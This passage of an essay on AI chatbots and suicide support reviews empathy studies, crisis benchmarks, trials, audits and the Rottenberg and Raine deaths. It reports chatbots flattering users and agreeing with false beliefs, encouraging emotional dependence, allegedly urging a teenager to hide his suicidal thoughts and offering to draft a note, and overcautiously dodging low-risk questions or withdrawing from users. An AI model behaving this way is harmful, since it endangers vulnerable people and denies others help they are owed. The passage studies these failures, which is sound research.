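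Wenger's team also tested Perry's point about effort. As she would expect, people felt more heard when they thought more effort had gone into a reply. But they thought the AI had made more effort than the humans. They may have been answering as if a person had written the AI's text, or may have taken a long and careful reply as a sign of hard work. Either way, people can credit a chatbot with effort it didn't make. They did not reliably feel more connected to the AI than to good human writers, or find its replies more authentic.

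Perry and Inzlicht, who disagree about the value of empathic AI, have since reviewed these experiments together in *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026). They accept that people find AI-written messages more empathic than human-written ones, that people like the same messages less when they are labeled as AI-written, and that people still prefer human empathy. Their remaining disagreement is over how much that preference should count when no human is available.

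### Feeling better and being safer

These experiments mostly dealt with ordinary troubles. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) say their studies of AI support covered minor everyday upsets and measured the effects immediately, so they can't show whether the findings apply to serious distress or how long any benefit lasts. Researchers could hardly assign suicidal people at random to receive a falsely labelled reply, so direct evidence from the people most relevant to this question will have to come from other kinds of study.

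A single reply also differs from a crisis conversation, in which the helper has to ask a question, take in the answer and ask again. For longer exchanges, Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite research in which people benefited emotionally from talking about their feelings for 25 minutes, whether they believed their partner was a human or an AI. Wenger and colleagues suggest that people may avoid AI less after repeated good experiences with it. They also ask how the comparison would change if the reply were spoken or given in person. A friend might do far better than the strangers in their experiments, who did not know the recipient and could not visit.

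The most serious limitation is that a reply can score well and leave the person in danger. Suppose the person who wrote about the dog receives the reply, "It sounds as though you've found some peace, and how lovely that your sister can give the dog a home." An outside judge might well rate this as compassionate because it paraphrases the message, validates the feeling and sounds warm, but it treats a possible goodbye as good news. "Are you thinking of killing yourself?" offers no comfort and might score worse, but the situation requires it. Desmond Ong, who led the review with Perry and Inzlicht, told the Association for Psychological Science that validating language "in the wrong context, could actually be very harmful".

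Defenders of chatbots can accept this and still argue that comfort matters for safety. Fewer callers hung up on helpers whom Mishara's observers rated as empathetic, and a helper can't ask anything more after the caller hangs up. If a chatbot's replies keep someone typing, there is still time to find out what they intend to do. But the chatbot has to ask, and compassion scores don't measure whether it does.

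## Tests of chatbots in simulated crises

Researchers can test whether a chatbot asks the question by sending it messages from imaginary people in danger and grading its replies. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 language models this way, using 718 conversations about suicide, self-harm and severe distress. Rein, Oathout and their colleagues work at Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers.

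### How DistressBench scores a reply

Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of every conversation. The user sends one message in 299 conversations and three in almost all the others. The second and third messages stay the same whatever the model replies.

Each conversation has its own list of 6 to 20 criteria for a good final reply, with weights from 1 to 20. A language model drafted most of the lists. Clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the draft criteria, added many more and set the weights. The score for a reply is

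S = Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and ℓᵢ is 1 if the reply meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a clinician wrote three criteria for the message about the sister and the dog: the reply asks directly about suicide (20 points), gives the number of a crisis line (12), and responds warmly to the thanks (8). A reply that meets the first and third criteria but leaves out the crisis line earns 28 of the 40 points, or 70%.

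Three language models judge whether a reply meets each criterion, and the majority decides. On a sample of 75 conversations, this panel agreed with clinicians more closely than the clinicians agreed with one another (0.73 against 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Part of that advantage comes from voting, because two models can outvote a third that makes a mistake.

### Caring words and missing steps

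The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%. The median model scored 71.4%, and the weakest, Meta's older Llama 4 Maverick, scored 41.2%. Reference answers that clinicians had prepared scored 98.7%. The best model met every criterion in 40.4% of conversations, and the median model did so in 2.3%.

The models were good at avoiding harm and much less good at doing something useful:

| What the reply has to do | Median score | Best score |
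|---|---|---|
| Avoid shaming or talking down to the user | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Contain nothing harmful | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion without flattery | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the distress and what kind it is | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give suitable crisis resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Offer steps that reduce the distress (de-escalation) | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Say that it is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

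The last row matters least. The program that drafted the criteria put a disclaimer in every list, but clinicians cut the disclaimer's weight to about 5% of the total. De-escalation is a more serious weakness, because several models scored below 50% on it despite scoring above 85% on compassion.

Rein and colleagues then looked only at conversations in which a model had met every criterion for recognising the crisis. In 35.3% of these, the final reply still left out at least one resource that the clinician had asked for, such as a particular crisis service. The rate ranged from 15.9% for the best model to 69.6% for the weakest.

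Even in the incomplete conversations, which made up a third of those where the model had understood the user, the models usually pointed to human help. In a random sample of 200, they did so in 94.5% and named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. In 5.5% the model offered no route to a person, and in 8% it offered none that was adequate to the danger. The scoring is also strict. In about a fifth of the sampled conversations with several messages, the model had suggested a source of help earlier but left it out of the final reply. This counts as a miss, although a friend who has just given someone a number might reasonably not repeat it.

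A different test showed the same weakness. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) has one language model play a user while the chatbot being tested responds. The first model works from descriptions of 100 people, 30 at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at none. A third model grades five things, including whether the chatbot notices the risk, asks about it and guides the user to human care. Rein and colleagues report that when Bentley and others applied this test to ten general-purpose models, the models were best at detecting risk, but none scored more than 30 out of 100 on guiding the user to human care.

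The agreement is good evidence that the weakness is in the models and not in one set of criteria. But VERA-MH measures only the text a model produces, so it doesn't count other help an app may give the user, such as a crisis number in a pop-up.

### Missing motivation or missing training

Someone who accepts premise 3 could say that a system without feeling would produce just these results. On this view, the model detects the danger and responds with kind words, but stops short of the practical steps because nothing makes it want the person to live. Damasio's patient Elliot likewise knew what to do and didn't do it. The models also scored about the same when the user was planning self-harm (70.0% on average) as when the user was acting on the plan (71.9%), whereas a frightened friend would surely try harder as the danger grew. This comparison is limited, though, because clinicians wrote separate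 criteria for each conversation and may have asked for more when the danger was greater.

The spread of scores is evidence against the need for a body. As far as anyone knows, none of the 25 models has ever felt anything, but their scores range from 41.2% to 88.4%, with the same company's models at the top and the bottom. Since all of them lack a body, that lack can't explain why one scores twice as high as another. The differences must come from how developers built, trained and set up the models. On de-escalation, the skill that looks most like wanting to help, the best model scored 74.6%, while the median was 46.0%. So if the median model is missing something like motivation, developers can supply a good deal of it without a body.

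The results can't rule out that a lack of feeling sets a limit somewhere above 88.4%, but they give little reason to believe it does.

Rein and colleagues also tested whether the models failed because they couldn't tell a complete reply from an incomplete one. They showed each of 22 models one of its own replies that had missed a criterion, next to a reply that met it, and asked which was the better message to send. Then they stated the criterion and asked which reply satisfied it. The models' inability to tell the difference accounted for only 4.1% of the lost points. For 85.0% of them, the model had not chosen the reply that met the criterion as the better message, but identified it once the criterion was stated.

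This looks more like a difference in standards than a lack of knowledge. When the missing item was a crisis resource, the models defended leaving it out in 39.4% of their written explanations. Sometimes they may have been right, since a person who mentions feeling hopeless could feel dismissed if the immediate response is a list of telephone numbers. Rein and colleagues say their study can't settle whose judgement is clinically correct. The models' preference also depended partly on style. They chose the better reply 10.4% of the time when a clinician had prepared it, but 34.0% when it came from another model.

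One result shows how a fixed procedure can go wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned no text on 7.5% of attempts, apparently because a filter blocked the reply. This happened in 34.2% of conversations where the user grew steadily more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. The filter seems to have reacted to hostile language rather than danger. A test that counts refusals as safe would have given these empty replies the highest score. The researchers could not tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to access the model. The newer Fable 5.1 returned no text on only 1.7% of attempts.

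### What a high score leaves open

A language model drafted most of the clinicians' answers, which scored 98.7%, and clinicians revised them with the criteria in front of them. The score shows that a reply can meet nearly all the criteria, but not that a counsellor typing unaided on a text line would do so. Human helpers also leave out important steps. On monitored crisis calls, they failed to ask half of the callers about suicide. Without a score for unaided humans, we can't say whether 88.4% is worse than a trained person would score, about the same, or better.

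Meeting more criteria may not make a reply better overall. For 492 replies, clinicians also said whether they would send the message to the user. The replies they would send met 66.5% of the criteria, modestly more than the 58.2% met by the others. The clinicians hardly agreed with one another about which replies to send. Even if the general steps for helping a suicidal person are well settled, experts can disagree a great deal about whether a particular message carries them out well.

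Longer replies have more chances to meet a criterion. Muse Spark 1.2 typically wrote 747 words, compared with 320 for the median model, and a statistical adjustment for length moved it from first place to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, because giving a phone number and a safety plan takes words. But a person in acute distress may not read 747 words, and a checklist of what a reply contains doesn't measure whether they would.

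Scale AI also has a conflict of interest. It sells evaluations, and Meta, whose models took the top three places, bought a large stake in it in 2025. Rein and colleagues checked whether the Meta model on their panel of judges had favoured Meta's models. Muse Spark 1.2 still came first without that judge, and an entirely different panel ranked the same five models highest, in the same order. These checks make biased judging unlikely, but it would be better to have the result from a laboratory with no such ties.

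All these tests also depend on how realistic their simulated users are. A fixed script can't react to what the chatbot says, and a language model playing the user may not react as a person would. Belli and colleagues found that their first simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely, so they instructed later versions to match the character's way of speaking and to leave if the conversation stopped being useful. Li, Narang and colleagues (2026), in *SimAI*, criticise existing simulators for largely ignoring the psychological mechanisms behind people's behaviour, and offer one designed to model them. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) avoid part of the problem by giving models the earlier messages from real transcripts of harmful conversations and grading how the models continue them.

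These tests stop before the last of the five steps, because even a perfectly realistic simulated user can't be saved. The tests can't show whether a real person would have accepted the help.

### Signs that nobody states

The message about the dog never mentions death, and in several tests, chatbots did worst on messages of this kind. For *Between Help and Harm* (*JMIR Mental Health*, 2026), Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues gave five models the same 2,046 messages from public collections of mental health conversations. Another model graded the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using a scale that psychologists had designed. Several of the five were generally reliable when the user stated the crisis outright, but all five handled indirect or ambiguous signs poorly, relied on formulaic answers and often misread the user's circumstances.

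Here too, the systems differed widely even though none of them has a body. GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek V3.2 produced very few harmful replies, while GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast produced noticeably more. Several of these were small or fast versions, so the same companies' best models might have done better.

Other testers describe similar failures. Fortune's *chatbots are becoming mental health tools before they are ready* (2026) describes an evaluation in which leading models generally caught direct suicide threats but were less reliable when the risk showed in remarks about food, withdrawal or hopelessness. Common Sense Media (2025), which tested chatbots as a teenager might use them, calls these signs "missed breadcrumbs". In its tests, the chatbots got sidetracked by minor details or looked for a medical explanation when the signs pointed to a psychiatric emergency.

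Danziger's patients, who had never felt pain, showed a similar pattern, tending to underestimate pain when no face or words conveyed it. A defender of premise 1 could argue that both the chatbots and the patients lack the bodily experience that would help them recognize suffering when nobody spells it out. But the relatives Hofmann and Wagner interviewed had ordinary feelings and still took a tidied basement for good news, which makes this argument less convincing. Almost everyone finds hints about suicide hard to read, and knowing what pain feels like doesn't obviously help anyone see that giving away a dog may be one.

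Chatbots can also easily miss indirect signs of a crisis when the user asks for something else. Axios' *Study* describes how Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. To make the simulated users more realistic, Transluce drew on anonymised patterns that OpenAI and Anthropic had found in real chats. According to Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots*, the tests covered 77 model versions, and recent ones very rarely encouraged suicide directly.

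Even so, most models were too willing to help with farewell notes, suicide-themed fiction and other tasks when the user's distress should have been apparent. Many replies advised the user to seek support and then supplied what the user had asked for. Axios notes that this is an improvement on older models, which were more likely to give harmful material without such advice. A test that only checks for a crisis number would pass some of these replies.

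Suppose the writer had first asked the chatbot to help draft a letter telling the sister what the dog eats and which vet to call. A system trained mainly to complete tasks would write a clear and affectionate letter. A friend would probably ask why the dog was going to the sister. The friend has the advantage of not having been trained to treat every request as a job to finish, which has little to do with feeling pain.

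A chatbot can also be too suspicious. Someone rehoming a pet may just be moving abroad, and a chatbot that treated every such message as an emergency would soon lose people's trust. DistressBench provides little information about these false alarms because all its users are in some kind of distress. Developers can check for them using the ten risk-free characters in VERA-MH.

### Longer conversations

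In DistressBench, models scored 74.2% on average when the user sent one message and 68.5% when the user sent several. The longer conversations may just have been harder or graded on stricter criteria. Rein and colleagues tried to test whether replies got worse from one turn to the next, but gave up because clinicians could not agree on how safe each turn was.

*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers had a language model play 30 kinds of user, each combining one of five conditions (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with one of six aims, such as getting approval for a risky action. Each kind of user had three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine chatbots, 810 in total. Another model scored every turn for 13 kinds of risk.

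Concerning behaviour generally increased as the conversations went on, most steeply with users who had mania or psychosis. Weilnhammer and colleagues think the cause is a loop in which ordinary support reinforces the user's particular problem. A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder asks whether something is contaminated, and the chatbot says that it's fine. The person feels better for a while and then asks again, so the reassurance keeps the illness going. Someone with depression explains why it makes sense to stop seeing friends, and the chatbot agrees that this is understandable. A judge who saw only one of these replies might rate it highly for compassion.

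These figures don't measure how often such loops occur among real users, because the model playing the user had instructions to look for weaknesses. Newer chatbots were safer than older ones, except for xAI's Grok models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest risk and Grok 4 the highest. Developers have since replaced most of the nine chatbots, so the upward trend within conversations may be smaller today.

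A supplement to DistressBench suggests that the problem persists. Human testers held 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with one small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and tried hard to make it behave harmfully. They recorded at least one violation in 18 of the 20. The most common, in 15 conversations, was flattering or agreeing with a user in crisis, and in 10 the model encouraged emotional dependence. Because the testers were trying to make a single model fail, the results show that long conversations can go wrong but not how often they do.

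Models can also fail by withdrawing from the user. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, found that one open model, OLMo-2-32b, became less likely to invite the user to keep talking as the signs of suicide risk accumulated. We might attribute this to personal distress in a person, but training a model to be cautious about dangerous subjects could produce the same withdrawal without any distress. Judd and colleagues warn that people could feel dismissed or abandoned, so the effect on the user may be similar in both cases.

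None of these tests closely resembles the example, in which the writer thanks the listener for a year of conversations. Even VERA-MH, whose conversations run up to 30 turns, starts each one with no history. A chatbot with a stored record might notice that the writer had been miserable in March and was suddenly calm in December, but it might also have spent the year agreeing with everything the writer said.

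### Training a model to sound warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested what else changes when a chatbot is trained on warmer language to make it seem more caring. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations with more empathy and validation while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions that have a correct answer.

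The warm versions' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average, and 8.6 points higher on medical questions. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, because the warm versions agreed with the user more often. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm version offers sympathy and then agrees.

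Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Training three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same replies did not have this effect, so the extra training alone was not the cause. The warm models did about as well as the originals on most tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and refused harmful requests about as often, so standard checks would have missed the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without extra training, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

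The experiment used factual questions rather than crises, and developers may have better ways of making a model warm. But the errors were most frequent with sad users, and suicidal people often hold false beliefs, for example that their family would be better off without them. A listener who wants to be agreeable will find it hard to dispute such beliefs. Ibrahim and colleagues also found early signs that the warm models agreed with users too readily when giving personal advice.

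This flaw may well come from people, though critics of chatbots could blame it on copying a caring person's manner without the care. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people often soften hard truths and tell white lies to protect a relationship. They suggest that the models learned the habit from human conversations, or from human raters who preferred a warm answer to a correct one. If so, the models learned both the caring manner and the flaw from people, who do have feelings.

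To remedy this, they propose training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. They say it is still an open question whether this would preserve both the warmth and the accuracy.

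## Real users: trials, conversation records and deaths

Unlike simulated crises, a randomised trial can show whether a chatbot helps real people, because researchers follow participants for weeks and compare them with similar people who didn't use it. Researchers at Dartmouth College ran such a trial of Therabot, a chatbot they had built to treat mental illness.

### Therabot against a waiting list

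Therabot composes its own replies, as ChatGPT does. Its developers trained it on material based on established psychotherapy methods, including cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau report that the team used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. The team randomly assigned them to Therabot or a waiting list.

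Among people who used Therabot, depressive symptoms fell by 51% on average, anxiety symptoms by 31% and concerns related to eating disorders by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that Therabot reduced all three more than being on a waiting list did.

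The 51% is probably larger than Therabot's own effect, because some people get better while they wait. A waiting list also gives people nobody to talk to, so the trial can't separate the effect of Therabot's replies from the effect of having something to turn to. But for many people a waiting list is the realistic alternative. Nicholas Jacobson, one of the researchers, says in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that the United States has one available provider for every 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety.

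National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* gives the researchers' explanations for the result: Therabot used therapies already known to work, people could reach it at any hour, and it could hold an open-ended conversation. None of these requires the program to feel anything. The trial didn't test the three factors separately, so the explanations are only suggestions. People with serious symptoms did improve with a program that, as far as anyone knows, has no feelings, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that all good care needs felt empathy.

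Premise 2 is about emergencies, though, and an average over several weeks can hide a disastrous response to one. If one user in a hundred gets a terrible reply in an emergency, the average hardly changes. A therapist who handles one session badly can often put it right in the next, but someone in immediate danger may not have a next session. Helping a person worry less over a month takes patience and repetition, while an emergency requires someone to judge the danger quickly and get the person to safety. The trial had 210 participants, only some of whom were given the chatbot, so few emergencies can have arisen, whether or not the team screened out people at high risk.

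The researchers don't claim that Therabot could manage such a night alone. According to Dartmouth, they warn that generative AI can become dangerous to people in a mental health crisis when no clinician oversees it.

### More than a million people a week

Most people who confide in a chatbot use a general-purpose one, with no clinician involved. OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent".

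That is a small share of a very large number. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applies it to the roughly 800 million weekly users of the time:

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users. If the rate has stayed the same, it would now correspond to 1.35 million people.

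OpenAI warns that its estimate could change materially, because rare events are difficult to count. In an invented example, one user in 1,000 expresses suicidal intent, and a detector catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everybody else. Among a million users, it would flag 900 correctly and 999 wrongly. More than half of the flags would be false alarms, even though the detector would be right about almost every user. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases.

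The estimate could also be too low, since it covers only explicit signs and would leave out the person who wrote about the sister and the dog.

OpenAI published these figures along with an update to its model. It estimates that, in conversations about suicide and self-harm, the update cut the rate of replies that fell short of its own standards by 65%. In more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, the new version of GPT-5 met the standards 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

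OpenAI set the standards and did most of the measuring. It also doesn't say what share of replies in ordinary use was bad initially, so the 65% reduction doesn't show how many bad replies remain. If the share had been 10%, it would now be 3.5%. If 1.2 million people a week each depended on one reply, 42,000 of them would still get a bad one.

The improvement is still some evidence against premise 3, as was the spread of scores in simulated crises. OpenAI attributes the improvement to changes in how it trained the model and in which model answered sensitive messages. But the conversation records don't show what happened to users afterwards, including whether they called a helpline, told a friend or died.

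### An audit of 20,000 conversations

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in a sample of 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot that Slingshot AI built for mental health support. The conversations came from users who had agreed to share them, half from September 2025 and half from December.

Ash has two safeguards. Its developers trained the model partly on psychotherapy records with identifying details removed, and taught it to direct people at risk to services such as 988. Separately, a classifier reads what the user types but not the model's replies. If it finds a risk of suicide, the app shows a banner with crisis resources, regardless of what the model says. A fixed procedure like this might substitute for being moved to help, and it still works if the course of the conversation leads the model to miss the danger.

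To find failures, the researchers had a language model check every conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They picked out conversations that the model had flagged but the classifier had not. Two clinical psychologists read those and decided whether there was a real risk and whether Ash had offered crisis resources anyway. A third psychologist settled disagreements.

They found no conversation in which a user at risk of suicide went without crisis resources. In three conversations, the user mentioned self-harm without suicidal intent and neither safeguard responded. Those three are 0.015% of all the conversations, but most conversations contained no risk to miss. They are 0.38% of the conversations the judge had flagged, which implies that it flagged about 790.

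This is encouraging, but the psychologists saw only what the judge had picked out. If the judge and the classifier both missed a hint, the conversation counted as safe, and both could easily miss the message about the dog. The search was also less thorough for the December conversations, which the psychologists saw only if the judge had flagged them in at least three of its four readings, whereas one was enough in the September batch. Stamatis and colleagues accept that their figure is a lower bound on the real failure rate.

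Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, so the company was largely evaluating its own product. The audit's count is not independent, even though two of the researchers work at universities and the ethics board at New York University's medical school approved the study. The researchers also counted a case as handled once the crisis resources appeared on the screen.

The same paper compares Ash's model with versions of GPT-5 on questions about suicide. Ash answered 11% of the questions directly, while GPT-5 answered 54%, and the paper presents these figures as rates of enabling or harmful content. But one of the questions comes from somebody who is having suicidal thoughts and wants advice, which a good helper should answer. Ash also directly answered only about 5% of the questions that clinicians considered least risky, whereas the GPT-5 models answered them all. Some of Ash's safety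 may therefore come from avoiding direct answers even when the risk is low, and a person who asks an innocent question and gets a helpline number may not ask another.

### Sophie Rottenberg

In February 2025 Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in Ithaca, New York, her parents' home town. Her parents had known she was anxious and depressed, but not that she was thinking of suicide. Months later, her best friend looked through her laptop and found that she had been confiding in ChatGPT. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, shared the log of nearly 1,800 pages with NPR, which published *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* in August 2026.

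Rottenberg used ChatGPT for recipes and job applications, and had also given it a prompt from Reddit that told it to act as a therapist called Harry. When she wrote that she was having suicidal thoughts, it called her brave for saying so and gave her a six-step plan that included finding professional help, listing emergency contacts and calling 988. It is unclear whether she contacted 988, and Reiley says her daughter was unable to act on much of the advice. The chatbot didn't alert anyone, and the human therapist Rottenberg was seeing didn't know she was suicidal.

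Noticing was easy because she said it outright. The reply was kind and contained much of what clinicians look for when they grade responses to simulated crises. Things went wrong at the last two steps. A safety plan takes work that severely depressed people often can't do. Someone had to find out whether she had managed it and, if she hadn't, do some of it for her.

A frightened friend who received the same messages would probably have told her parents. This detail of the case best supports premise 2, since fear makes people break a confidence when politeness would keep them quiet. But the friend would also have had a phone and known whom to call. ChatGPT then had no system for contacting anyone on behalf of an adult user, so even a chatbot that felt terror could have done little more than reply to her. ChatGPT most clearly lacked the authority to act and a person to alert.

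The people around Rottenberg had every kind of feeling the argument requires. Her father studies depression for a living and has suffered from it himself. He found her the therapist, and her parents hugged her in the mornings. None of them had the information, which she had given only to a listener that could not use it.

Reiley thinks the chatbot is part of the reason. Without it, she says, more of her daughter's distress would have shown in her relationships with real people, and "she might be alive today." This fits the finding that people tell a virtual agent things they would be ashamed to tell a person. Her claim can't be checked in a single case, because many people hid suicidal thoughts from their families long before chatbots existed. If she is right, though, the ease of confiding in a chatbot is dangerous whenever the chatbot doesn't alert anyone else.

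Reiley was also enraged that the chatbot had answered questions about drugs and doses as though it were a qualified professional, which is a fault of training. A user asked ChatGPT to act as a therapist, and it did so without a therapist's supervision or duty to step in. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that, in separate lawsuits over a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI has argued that the law should not hold it to the standard that requires psychotherapists to warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats of violence.

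### The Raine family's lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and that within months it had become his closest confidant. It also alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, offered to draft a note, and urged him to keep his suicidal thoughts from his family. When he said he was close to his brother, ChatGPT allegedly replied that the brother had "only met the version of you you let him see".

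According to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the claim that OpenAI already had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

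OpenAI disputes this account. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that OpenAI told the court ChatGPT had directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI also said Raine had told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that need more context.

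Neither account has been tested at trial. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raine case among similar lawsuits over ChatGPT, which the court has since brought together. In August 2026 the judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

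The two accounts don't directly contradict each other. The complaint refers to thousands of chats, and a program could recommend a helpline in 100 of them and do harm in others. In the Transluce simulations, too, models often advised users to seek support but then gave them what they had asked for.

If the allegations are true, software scored the messages as dangerous, but the model that wrote the replies carried on as before, and no score, however high, brought in a human being. When a person feels alarmed, the feeling that tells her something is wrong usually also stops her from chatting. In software, somebody has to write a rule that ends the ordinary conversation or calls in a reviewer. OpenAI could have written one without giving ChatGPT any feelings.

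The family's lawyers blame the instructions that OpenAI gave the model. They allege that in May 2024 the company replaced an outright refusal to discuss self-harm with an instruction to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and never to leave the conversation. If so, OpenAI wanted the model to make users feel heard, which crisis callers value in a counsellor, but the model lacked a counsellor's power to send help even when the caller refuses it. If OpenAI's account is closer to the truth, the clearest failure was at the last step. Raine was advised many times to seek help, but the advice did not lead to help that kept him alive, which can also happen with human helpers.

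Memory may also have mattered. On the day the family sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* and acknowledged that its safeguards could break down in long conversations. It also said it was looking for ways to ensure that someone who expressed suicidal intent in one chat would still get a suitable response in another. OpenAI has since introduced "safety summaries", which carry relevant warnings forward within and between conversations. A friend would remember from one day to the next without such a feature, but remembering does not depend on having felt pain, and anyone with good notes can do it.

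We can't tell from these two deaths whether chatbots make suicide more or less common. The cases became public because someone died. A person who typed to ChatGPT at four in the morning and then decided to wake her sister has no reason to go to court, and few reporters will hear of her. With more than a million people a week expressing suicidal plans or intent, some would die even if every reply were as good as possible. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare deaths among similar people with and without access to a chatbot.

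### Calling in somebody who can act

In May 2026 OpenAI began letting adult ChatGPT users nominate one other adult to be alerted if the user seems to be in serious danger of self-harm. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the nominee has a week to accept. If software then detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained people reviews the case, ideally in under an hour. If they agree that it looks serious, the contact gets a short message, without details of the chat, saying that self-harm has come up and encouraging them to check in.

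This feature adds the step that was missing in Rottenberg's case. Software detects possible danger, trained strangers assess it, and a friend goes to the house. The software doesn't need to feel anything, but the design relies on the friend caring enough to go.

It might not have saved Rottenberg, who had kept the danger from everyone close to her, because it works only for people who switch it on and name someone in advance. Raine would have been too young to use it. A few months after his death, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can alert a parent when a teenager shows signs of acute distress. Nobody seems to have measured whether such alerts make people less open with chatbots. People may tell a chatbot the truth partly because it tells no one else, and some may stop if they think it will.

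Trusted Contact is easy to miss. When NPR looked for it in September 2026, neither the reporter, who already used ChatGPT, nor her editor had ever received a notice about it. A colleague opened a new account and saw no mention of it. When asked by voice, the chatbot said the reporter might be thinking of another app, and it confirmed that the feature existed only after she corrected it. OpenAI told NPR that the feature does not yet work with voice, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who is typing and seems suicidal. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers. NPR's check covered only a few journalists, but people have to set up this safeguard beforehand, so it does little good if they don't know about it.

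Suicide prevention experts gave NPR mixed opinions of the feature. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University would prefer OpenAI to offer it to every user before any emergency. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention charity, found it fairly simple to set up, but thought it might be harder for someone very upset. In her organisation's focus groups, people who had lived with suicidal thoughts said they would like to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly.

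Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, pointed out that suicidal people often believe they are a burden. They may therefore refuse to name anyone, and Lockman doubts that a chatbot can persuade them as a trained clinician might. She thinks the feature could help some people, but wants research on its effects before she believes it saves lives.

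## Artificial agents with body-like needs

Trusted Contact makes up for a chatbot's lack of feeling by alerting a person who cares about the user. Some researchers agree that empathy depends on a vulnerable body, but propose instead to give the machine something like one, so that events can go well or badly for the machine itself.

### Needs as a source of motives

Homeostasis is the process by which a living thing keeps its internal states, such as temperature, blood sugar and water, within limits it can survive. Engineers can copy the pattern in a program that learns by trial and error to earn reward. They give the program an internal variable, such as an energy level, and a target for it. The drive, D, measures how far the variable is from the target, and the reward at each step is

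r = β(D_before − D_after)

where β is a constant that sets the scale. The program gains reward when it moves towards the target and loses reward when it drifts away, so it learns to look after its own state.

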